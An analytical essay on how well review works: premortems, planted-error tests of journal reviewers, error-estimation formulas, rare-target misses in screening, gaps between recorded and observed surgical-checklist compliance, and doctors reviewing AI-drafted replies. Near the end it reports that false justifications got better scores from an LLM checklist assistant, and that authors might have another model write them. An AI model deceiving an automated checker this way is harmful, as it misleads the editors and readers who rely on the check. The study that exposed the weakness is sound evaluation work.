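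Later experiments found a similar drop in confidence. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to judge a university's plan to deal with a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Confidence fell more among students who imagined that the plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence changed similarly whether people did a premortem alone or in groups. That is encouraging for someone who approves work alone, but 43 people are too few to show that working alone is just as good.

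*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a much larger set of studies, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some then imagined a bad outcome and gave reasons for it, while others imagined a good outcome, an unspecified outcome or nothing.

The premortem reduced confidence, but it also led people to blame more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Some of these explanations may have been correct, since viewers can't control a basketball game. However, people who imagined success at the same task were less likely to give outside causes, so the imagined result influenced their explanations. Participants could also act to improve their results, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction, but the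 premortem made no difference to whether they did.

### From reasons to results

At least one experiment measured what people did after a premortem. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 university cadets completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams made significantly fewer errors and had better plans, and the course took no longer overall.

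Every team worked under both conditions, so the result can't come from better teams being assigned to the premortem. But with only 48 cadets, there were few teams. The errors were mistakes made during a physical challenge that began minutes after planning, so the team could act immediately on anything it had thought of.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, during year-long video game projects. Early on, the teams did a premortem and listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Teams commonly worried that their game was too complex, for example because it had too many levels. Few then simplified their plans, which shows that a team can identify a problem and a solution and still keep its original plan. Journal authors similarly left many reviewers' requests unanswered.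 The game study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the premortems improved the games.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants in a government premortem may also weaken or delay a good strategy to try to remove all risk, and that news of the exercise may leak to the press or Congress. They therefore held their own premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. Secrecy may make people more candid, but an approver who wasn't in the room can't see which objections came up or what anyone did about them.

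### Why a false figure can survive

Klein describes a project to supply software to military planners. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting warned that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. Klein chose this example because it went well, so it doesn't show how often premortems succeed, but it does illustrate that they are good at getting people to share what they already know or suspect.

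In the bus example, any of the three methods could raise the problem of passengers without smartphones, because council members know their town. Dialectical inquiry is the most likely to produce the missing option of smaller buses, because it requires somebody to write a counter-plan. But suppose the other town's report gives savings of 13 percent, and the person who drafted the plan wrote 30. Council members who haven't opened the report can't know this. A devil's advocate could argue that the other town is too different to be a useful comparison and still accept the wrong figure.

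The argument might still lead someone to check. If a premortem produces the reason "the savings never appeared", the obvious next step is to find out where the 30 percent came from. An approver with time to open only a few sources could use the imagined failures to choose them, starting with those for the figures the plan depends on most. This would do little to expose a false citation in a background paragraph, since the plan could succeed or fail without it. Someone could imagine the failure "a journalist discovered that our references don't exist", but would then have to look up the references to find out which ones don't exist.

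## Planted-error tests of reviewers

In a planted-error test, the tester inserts a known number of errors into a document and records where they are. Reviewers then examine the document in the usual way, and the tester compares their comments with the list to see what share of the planted errors they caught. A premortem, by contrast, may produce twenty objections to a plan, but nobody can say what share of the plan's flaws that is without knowing how many there were.

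### Designing a test

The detection rate is informative only if the planted errors resemble the ones writers make. A misspelt heading is easier to find than a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data. Reviewers must also be able to find each error. If the tester changes a percentage in the summary, the correct figure has to remain in a table or a source that the reviewer can open.

Testers usually count major and minor errors separately, because a reviewer who finds every typing mistake but misses the one fatal flaw can still have a high average score.

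If a document has only five planted errors, the detection rate depends heavily on luck, because each error moves it by 20 percentage points. But fifty errors make the document so bad that reviewers may become suspicious of everything in it, or give up and reject it.

Reviewers who expect a test may concentrate harder than usual, or try less hard because nothing depends on the result. Those who don't expect one behave more naturally, but the tester has to deceive them and then make sure that nobody uses the document with the planted errors. In either case, the tester should also count false alarms, which many tests leave out.

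### Journal reviewers

Medical journals ran the best-known tests. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent an emergency-medicine journal's reviewers a report of a fictitious migraine-drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who responded found about a third of the major errors, and 68 percent didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

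Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

Two groups in this experiment received the same instructions, but only one knew about the study. The published summary gives only their combined average of 1.9, so readers can't compare the groups to see whether expecting a test matters.

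Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training improves reviews. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They randomly assigned *BMJ* reviewers, who knew the papers were part of a study, to a one-day workshop, a self-study package or no training. Everyone received the first paper before the training. Those who reviewed it received the second two to three months after the training, and those who reviewed the second received the third about six months later.

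On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, as Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The later results were:

| | No training | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of 9 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of 9 | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
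| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

The differences in errors found were statistically significant for the second paper, but not for the third after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' first scores and for multiple comparisons. Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit was slight and no longer apparent by the last test. The trained reviewers didn't get worse; the gap narrowed because the untrained group's score rose more than theirs. The papers may also have differed in difficulty.

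Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without, which matches the results for the third paper. The confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90 errors, so some benefit may have lasted, though Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low. The trained reviewers still missed almost two thirds of the major errors.

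All three papers deserved rejection, so a higher rejection rate could mean that training made reviewers better at recognising bad research, or just harsher. The trial can't distinguish between the two because it included no sound paper.

The low counts also leave out errors that some reviewers noticed but did not report. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had unknowingly reviewed a doctored *BMJ* paper. She listed three fatal flaws, said there were more, and offered to look further if the editors wanted a full list. The editors never asked for one and presumably recorded her as having missed the rest. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper.

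This matters less if the reviewer only has to accept or reject a document. Three quarters of the untrained reviewers made the right recommendation on the second paper, although on average they reported only a quarter of its major errors. But an approver who asks for three corrections and signs the draft once the drafter has made them will leave the other errors in.

Stopping early doesn't explain all the misses either. The error reviewers detected most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Schroter and colleagues found that over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with less than 40 percent of those who didn't reject it. The second group had no reason to stop early, because they hadn't found enough to reject the paper.

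A test can also fail because reviewers discover where the papers came from. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers searched for related literature and found the published articles on which the papers were based. Some of these reviewers assumed that the work must be good, while others realised that someone had added errors and looked harder for them.

Readers who are told to look for errors may still miss them. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. If readers missed discrepancies independently, there would be about an even chance that 14 readers would all miss a typical one (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49).

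Researchers now also run planted-error tests on language models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in conference papers. Two older open-weight models found 12 percent of the errors, or 22 percent when told to cross-check each paper's claims.

### Spreadsheets and software

Detection rates are higher when people inspect a short document line by line. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students went cell by cell through a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent.

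The groups did well, but they found fewer errors than they would have if their members' chances of finding each error were independent. With three members who each had a 63 percent chance of finding any given error, all three would then miss it only 5 percent of the time (0.37³), and the groups would find 95 percent of the errors. They probably fell short because some errors were hard for everyone, though groups may also have dismissed some errors that a member had found.

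Software engineers have used known errors to compare ways of reviewing documents. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) studied 48 graduate students who worked in teams of three to inspect requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. The students either read freely, used a general checklist, or used a method called scenarios, in which each team member had questions about a different class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types.

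Teams that used scenarios found about 35 percent more faults than teams that used a checklist or read freely, and the checklist teams did no better than the free readers. Students who used scenarios were better at finding the faults their questions covered and no worse at finding the rest. Team meetings brought no net gain, because teams lost about as many faults that members had already found as they discovered new ones.

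Experiments have not consistently reproduced the advantage of scenarios. Porter and Votta (1998) found it again with 18 professional developers, but Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) in Italy and Sandahl and colleagues (1998) in Sweden found no significant difference between scenarios and the other methods they tested. Giving each reviewer a separate class of errors is therefore promising but not established. A scenario also both narrows the reviewer's responsibility and gives more specific instructions than a checklist, so if scenarios do help, these experiments can't show which change is responsible.

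### Estimating how many errors remain

A tester can use planted errors to estimate how many real ones a document contains. Suppose that someone plants 20 errors in a draft, and the reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 real errors that nobody knew about. They found 40 percent of the planted errors. If they also found 40 percent of the real ones, then:

Real errors in total = 12 / 0.4 = 30

Real errors remaining = 30 − 12 = 18

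Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. With 8 of 20 planted errors found, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 61 percent, so the total could be anywhere from about 20 to 55.

A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct the estimate if the planted errors are easier or harder to find than the real ones. People who plant errors tend to choose clear-cut ones, because they need to agree on whether a reviewer has found them. Suppose reviewers find 40 percent of the planted errors but only 20 percent of the real ones. The 12 real errors they found are then out of 60, so 48 remain, not the estimated 18. If the planted errors are harder to find than the real ones, the estimate is too high.

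The second method needs no planted errors, only two reviewers who work separately. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose that reviewer A finds 12 errors and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common. B found half of A's errors, so B presumably finds about half of all errors, and B's 10 are half of the total:

Errors in total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

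Errors found by at least one reviewer = 12 + 10 − 6 = 16

Errors remaining = 20 − 16 = 4

This is reassuring, but it assumes every error is equally easy to find. Suppose the draft really contains 40 errors, half of which can be found only by opening the sources, and neither reviewer opens them.

| | Present | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors visible in the draft | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
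| Errors visible only in the sources | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The reviewers' results are the same as before, so the estimate is still 20 errors with 4 remaining, but 24 actually remain. Less extreme differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low, but by less, because both reviewers find the easy errors and the overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. Panko's results suggest that this happens in practice. If reviewers discuss the draft before comparing lists, their lists will also overlap too much.

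Dividing up the work instead inflates the estimate. If A checks the figures and B checks the citations, they may find 12 and 10 errors with only 2 in common. The formula then gives 60 errors in total, even if the 20 they found are the only ones. The assigned scenarios that Porter and colleagues tested would make this estimate useless for the same reason.

Both estimates also require someone to confirm that the "real errors" are errors, because false alarms inflate the count. Planting errors that can only be found by checking the sources would at least reveal the problem in the table, because the reviewers would miss them all.

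### Rare errors

Documents in planted-error tests contain far more errors than most documents that reach an approver. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image, suggests that reviewers could miss a much larger share of errors in ordinary documents than in these tests. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

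People could miss more because they become worse at distinguishing targets from other objects, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It measures a person's ability to distinguish as

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that a screener detects 93 percent of weapons and raises false alarms on 15 percent of harmless bags. If weapons become rare, the screener detects 70 percent and raises false alarms on 2.4 percent. In both cases *d′* is about 2.5, so the screener's ability is unchanged. He or she has only become more reluctant to say that a weapon is present.

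Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell whether one was present did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because they were repeatedly told they were right to find nothing. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies found larger shifts than big ones.

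People may also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they then look at fewer objects. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that they lose concentration more often because so little happens.

These experiments used images, and reading a report is a different task, but an approver who has just signed fifty sound drafts has similar reasons to expect no errors in the next one. If the effect carries over to reports, a test that plants nine major errors in one paper overstates how often reviewers would notice a single error in an otherwise good paper.

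Airports deal with the problem by planting targets in real work. A system called Threat Image Projection adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. But the performance data are secret, and airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways.

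Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed very low. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms increased in a similar experiment by Wolfe and colleagues.

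The improvement was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved at finding each letter in proportion to how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking showed that their gaze went to shapes resembling the more common planted letter. An organisation that planted only invented citations in its drafts might therefore make its reviewers better at finding invented citations but not wrong figures. Becker and colleagues used very simple shapes, though, and consider it an open question whether planting a variety of weapons would help screeners find weapons in general.

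Using a second reviewer instead of planting errors avoids having to guess which errors to plant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the extra misses caused by rare targets and another in which it did not, and they warn that adding one may cost too much in practice.

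## Recorded compliance, observed compliance and checklists as legal protection

Hospitals usually judge their use of the surgical checklist by the forms that staff fill in, because counting forms is much easier than planting errors to test a checklist. Researchers who watch operations see far fewer checks than the forms record, although part of the difference comes from how they count.

### The British and Dutch figures

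According to The Hospitalist, Lucian Leape based his doubts about Ontario on checklist compliance figures from Britain and the Netherlands. Compliance in Britain was 55 percent before surgery and 9 percent after it, and Dutch teams complied fully in 39 percent of operations.

The British figures match those in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (Pickering and colleagues, 2013), which reports observations of 294 operations in five hospitals. Teams attempted the time out, the pause just before the incision, in 87 percent of operations, and the sign out, at the end, in only 9 percent. The 55 percent is the share of attempted time outs in which the team communicated all the required information. Leape's two figures therefore aren't comparable, because one measures how well teams did a check and the other how often they attempted one.

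Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, write that British administrative audits had put checklist use at 95 percent. That figure was only 8 points too high if "use" means attempting the time out, but far too high if it means attempting every pause. Attempted time outs ranged from 42 to 100 percent across hospitals, so an average is a poor guide to any one of them.

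Teams elsewhere also neglect the sign out. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, found that teams started the checklist in over 90 percent of cases but performed the sign out in fewer than half. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* suggests that this may be because no specific event triggers the sign out, whereas the time out has to come before the incision.

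The Dutch figure of 39 percent is recorded compliance. Biffl and colleagues attribute it to van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012), who used the records of 25,513 patients at a university hospital and didn't observe any operations. The figure therefore can't show that records overstate compliance, but it does show that staff sometimes leave a form incomplete even where an inspectorate requires the checklist.

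Many forms were incomplete, so van Klei and colleagues could compare deaths by how much of the checklist staff had completed. When staff completed all of it, the odds of death were 56 percent lower than before the hospital introduced it, but when they completed only part or none, the odds hadn't changed significantly. This is weaker evidence for completing the list than it looks, because Urbach and colleagues point out that teams mostly skip it for high-risk patients. The same objection applies to the Norwegian exclusions. For all patients together, the odds fell 15 percent, a result that doesn't depend on who got the full checklist but is still a before-and-after comparison.

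### Video and records of the same operations

The clearest way to measure the gap between recorded and observed compliance is to compare the two for the same operations. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, did this for 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen operating room with permanent video and sound recording. A nurse ticked off the hospital's 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. The researchers later watched the recordings and counted an item as completed if someone said it aloud at the right time.

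On average, teams completed 47 percent of the items according to the video and 89 percent according to the record. The table gives the number of operations, out of 45, in which each source shows an item as completed.

| | Video | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the anaesthetic | 45 | 39 |
| Need for antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Check of the blood-oxygen monitor | 1 | 36 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |
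| Anaesthetist's concerns | 10 | 40 |
| Needle, instrument and sponge count | 15 | 42 |

Some of these differences reflect steps that staff did silently or at the wrong time, rather than false records. Staff checked the blood-oxygen monitor and the anaesthetic machine, but silently. They counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but usually too early to qualify as part of the sign out. When they discussed the patient's position, they generally did so before the anaesthetic rather than at the time out. These four items make up about a quarter of the total gap, so the gap in actual safety steps must be smaller than 42 points.

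Silent checks can't explain the missing introductions, because an introduction has to be spoken. Five items that must be spoken, including the anaesthetist's and surgeon's concerns, account for about a fifth of the gap. Some teams may have introduced themselves earlier in the day, but the checklist calls for introductions at the time out, and the nurses recorded that they had happened then.

The nurses ticked either all or none of five items in the first part of the list, including antibiotics, expected blood loss and the display of scans. They ticked all five in 31 operations and none in the other 14. If they had recorded each item as it happened, some forms should have had two or three of these ticks. It seems more likely that they either completed this part of the form as a block or left it to the anaesthetic team. The records sometimes understated compliance instead, as in six operations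 where the nurse failed to record an identity check that the team had made.

The Copenhagen study covered a single operating room, and the researchers knew what they were testing when they watched the videos. But a similar pattern appeared at a children's hospital, where Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items. According to Biffl and colleagues, staff there had documented the pre-incision checks as complete in every case.

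A compliance rate can count incomplete checklists. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports 93 percent compliance, meaning that 93 percent of patients had a checklist form in their chart. Staff had ticked every item on only 22 percent of the forms.

### How being watched changes behaviour

The Hawthorne effect can be large. Srigley and colleagues (2014, *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*) put electronic counters on a hospital's hand-hygiene dispensers and found that staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. A hospital that measures compliance with announced visits will therefore probably overestimate it, and so underestimate how far its records differ from ordinary practice.

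In Colorado, Biffl and colleagues avoided this by training operating-room staff to secretly observe operations they weren't involved in. Across 854 operations at ten hospitals, teams confirmed the patient and procedure at least 95 percent of the time. But they introduced themselves in only 30 percent of operations and discussed the expected blood loss in 19 percent. In an earlier survey, more than 90 percent of the hospitals that replied had said they used the checklist. Such a survey measures little, because a hospital can truthfully say it uses the checklist even if its teams skip half the items.

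Secret observers can also be too harsh. As Biffl and colleagues acknowledge, a team that has worked together for years has little need for introductions, and an observer may not know this.

The Copenhagen staff knew about the cameras and had consented to them. Møller and colleagues think the cameras had little effect on how staff behaved because the system had been running for almost a year. If the cameras did affect behavior, teams probably complete less than 47 percent of the list when nobody is recording.

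### Why the gap lasts

Managers could close the gap by comparing a few forms with what happens in the operating room. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation might prefer not to. They argue that organisations adopt many formal procedures because regulators, funders and the public expect them, whether or not the procedures improve the work. Following such a procedure strictly may disrupt the work, but an organisation that abandoned it would lose support. The organisation avoids both problems by keeping the procedure formally but separating it from the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers assume that everyone acts in good faith and avoid inspections that would expose the difference.

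Ontario's reporting system fits this account. Urbach and colleagues explain that a coordinator, often the nurse in the room, decides whether the team completed the checklist. No independent observer watches the operation. The province publishes each hospital's completion rate for every six-month period. In the first half of 2013, the public saw reassuring figures, with nearly all of 97 large community hospitals reporting 99 or 100 percent and the lowest reporting 91.6 percent.

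For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in eight Canadian provinces in 2011. They concluded that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it wasn't. Urbach was one of the researchers, so his own work gives some support to Leape's doubts about the Ontario figures. However, the researchers had invited more than 900 people, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

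Decoupling, in which a checklist exists only on paper and leaves the work unchanged, doesn't explain everything. Teams in Copenhagen confirmed the patient's identity and the procedure aloud before every incision. They often skipped items that staff may have considered unnecessary for a routine operation or had dealt with elsewhere. Teams seem to do the items they find useful and record the rest anyway. The Dutch hospital also fits the theory poorly. It recorded full completion in just 39 percent of operations, and a hospital that kept records only for show would probably have recorded a higher figure.

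Recorded and observed compliance can also differ for more mundane reasons. A surgeon in British Columbia told Gagliardi and colleagues that a checklist counted as complete if the team had done some part of it. An anaesthetist in Ontario described an electronic record with only three boxes for the whole checklist. Even a nurse who wants to be accurate can't use such a form to record that the team did only half of a pause.

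Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that inspectors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to inspect. A successful audit can then reassure everyone even though nobody has looked at the work, which is why Power calls auditing a ritual. Ontario's percentage fits this description because it measures how often staff reported a check, not what the checks found.

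Power also warns of the opposite of decoupling, in which auditing takes over the work. One Ontario surgeon complained to Gagliardi and colleagues that documentation had "dramatically increased" and was taking time from patients, but this was a single opinion and nobody measured the time. Auditing doesn't inevitably become a ritual. In Colorado, the hospital association and a liability insurer doubted the reassuring survey and arranged for the secret observers.

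### Forms that protect the signer

Defensive documentation means keeping a record mainly in case someone asks questions later. A surgeon at an Ontario teaching hospital told Gagliardi and colleagues that nurses were inclined to mark the checklist complete because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Elsewhere, staff said there was no punishment for failing to use the checklist. Where both are true, a nurse may be questioned for recording that an item was skipped, even though the team faces no punishment for skipping it.

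This is the most direct evidence of self-protection in the Canadian interviews, but it is weak because the surgeon was describing other people's motives and no nurse is quoted as admitting to self-protection. The same forms could result from haste or from a belief that someone else had done the check.

Suppose an approver signs 200 drafts a year, and two of them contain a false claim that later causes a scandal. Checking the sources would take 30 minutes per draft, or 100 hours a year. Completing a form that says the draft has been "appropriately reviewed" takes two minutes, or less than seven hours a year. If investigators only ask whether the form exists, the form protects the approver as well as checking would. An approver who cares about the drafts may still check the sources, but the organisation doesn't reward them for it.

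Research on courts suggests that formal procedures can protect the organisations that have them. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed about a thousand US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule*. Judges increasingly treated the existence of measures such as grievance procedures as a sign of fair treatment, without examining whether the measures worked. These cases concern employers rather than people who sign checklists, but an employer who knows of them has a reason to create such procedures and less reason to make them effective.

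In auditing, Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) tested how people acting as jurors judged auditors after a failed audit. They report in *The Effects of Decision-Aid Use and Reliability on Jurors' Evaluations of Auditor Liability* that jurors held auditors more responsible for overriding a reliable decision aid than for following it. An auditor who thinks the aid is wrong about a particular client therefore has a legal reason to follow it anyway. This experiment and the court opinions show why people could benefit from completing forms without doing the checks, but they don't show that people do this.

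Liability can also encourage real checking. The Colorado insurer COPIC worried that skipped items could lead to operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. A completed form does little for an insurer after such an error, because the injury shows that the check failed or never took place. Likewise, if an approver signs a statement that every cited article exists, anyone with a search engine can find out if it is false. "Sources have been considered" is much safer to sign because it is hard to disprove, but that also means it gives the reader almost no assurance.

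### What records are good for

Records are still useful. Møller and colleagues could find the discrepancies in Copenhagen only because the hospital had kept a separate entry for each item. The Dutch records let van Klei and colleagues study more than 25,000 patients, far more than observers could have watched. Records are particularly useful when staff feel free to leave boxes empty. A manager can investigate why a team skips the sign out if the forms show the omission, but not if recorded compliance is always 100%.

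Records can also assign responsibility by showing who was supposed to do a check, but they may name the wrong person. An Ontario surgeon told Gagliardi and colleagues that nothing recorded whether anyone had asked about each item or whether each team member was present. If a nurse ticks "anaesthetist's concerns", she is recorded as responsible for a conversation that the anaesthetist should have started.

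Another argument is that filling in a form, even carelessly at first, can start a habit. Checking the patient's identity may be an example. Urbach and colleagues note that hospital accreditation bodies had long required it before the WHO checklist existed, and teams now do it almost without fail. But staff might have developed that habit anyway, because operating on the wrong patient is so obviously disastrous. Team introductions are a better test, since many teams see little need for them. In Copenhagen in 2021, more than ten years after the WHO published its list, nurses recorded introductions in 43 of 45 operations but teams made them at the time out in three, so years of ticking the box had evidently not created the habit.

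A checklist may still do good even when its forms are inaccurate. Some of the staff Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed said that the checklist had improved the timing or choice of antibiotics and led to fewer mislabelled specimens. These are impressions, but a hospital could measure the steps they describe.

### Checklists completed by software

Until recently, a completed checklist was at least evidence that somebody had spent time on it. Language models can now complete one in seconds. *CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program that fills in the reporting checklists journals require and produces a form ready to submit. The program reads the opening of a manuscript and chooses a suitable checklist. It then extracts the passages relevant to each section of the checklist and uses them to answer the items one by one, with an instruction to flag missing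 information.

The researchers tested the program on papers about AI in radiology, using experts' answers as the standard. It chose the right checklist for 90 percent of the papers and answered 88 percent of the items correctly. The whole process averaged 12.5 seconds per manuscript on an ordinary processor. The default model, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024, so a newer one might well do better.

The checklist's main purpose is to find omissions, and an accuracy of 88 percent doesn't show how well the program does that. If a paper lacks 3 of 25 required items, a program that marks every item as present is also 88 percent accurate, but it finds none of the omissions. Tripathi and colleagues don't give a separate detection rate for missing items. They say they counted some correctly flagged omissions as errors, so the program may be better at finding omissions than its overall score suggests. They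 found no invented content in its answers.

The researchers hope that less work for authors will mean better reporting. That could happen if authors read the software's answers and add what is missing, but they didn't test whether authors do either. The *PLOS ONE* trial is a reason for doubt, because requiring completed checklists hardly improved the papers. When software fills in the form, an author can meet the journal's requirement without reading a single item. The form may be more accurate than one filled in carelessly, but it is no longer evidence that the author checked the paper.

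An earlier experiment used a language model to check authors' answers instead of writing them. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as the limitations of their work and whether others can reproduce it. In 2024 the organisers offered authors an assistant that compared their answers with the paper and suggested improvements. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers to it. In a survey afterwards, more than 70 percent of respondents found it useful, and 70 percent said they would revise their paper or their answers. This is encouraging, but volunteers are probably more conscientious than most authors, and authors could revise their answers without improving the paper.

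The researchers also tried to deceive the assistant and found that false justifications for checklist answers could get better scores. The volunteers had little reason to do this, since they were using the assistant for advice. If a conference rejected papers with low scores, authors would have a strong reason to submit false justifications, and they could use another language model to write them. Current models may be harder to fool than the one from 2024, but these experiments don't show by how much.

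A journal could avoid part of this problem by running the software itself, ignoring the authors' justifications and sending them a list of what the manuscript lacks. At *BMJ Open*, a similar check by hand took 87 minutes per paper. Software could make such a check practical for every submission, provided someone first measures how many real omissions it finds and how many of its requests are groundless.

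## What people catch when they review AI drafts

When a language model writes a draft, a person has to find the errors. Doctors are an early example. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

### Twenty doctors and 18 replies

Biro and colleagues simulated this kind of review in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before sending. Four drafts contained a serious error. One got the name of a medication wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes,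 as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and 15 missed the one about a child. Only one doctor corrected all four. Journal reviewers missed a similar share of the major errors in planted-error tests, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

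Seven to nine of the doctors (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of review would therefore overestimate how well its doctors check drafts.

All but one of the doctors sent at least one draft with an error in it, yet after the exercise 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent called the drafts safe to use.

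The simulation had no comparison group, such as doctors who answered the same messages without a draft or who reviewed drafts written by a nurse, so it can't show that AI made the doctors less careful. Biro and colleagues plausibly suggest that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were sound, but a doctor who hadn't kept up with the vaccination guidance would have made the same mistake without a draft.

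Clinicians seem to treat the drafts differently in real work than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers live trials, many using GPT-4, a 2023 model. Clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. This gives reason to doubt that doctors routinely send AI text unread, but the simulation shows that an edited reply can still contain the error.

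### Checking figures against a table

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online and showed them ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure presented as extracted by an AI, which participants marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures by hand, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on such tables in earlier work.

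This was close to a source check with most of the work already done, because the table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen as the figure. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

In the experiment, the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI would last. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. Neither the accuracy of the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference.

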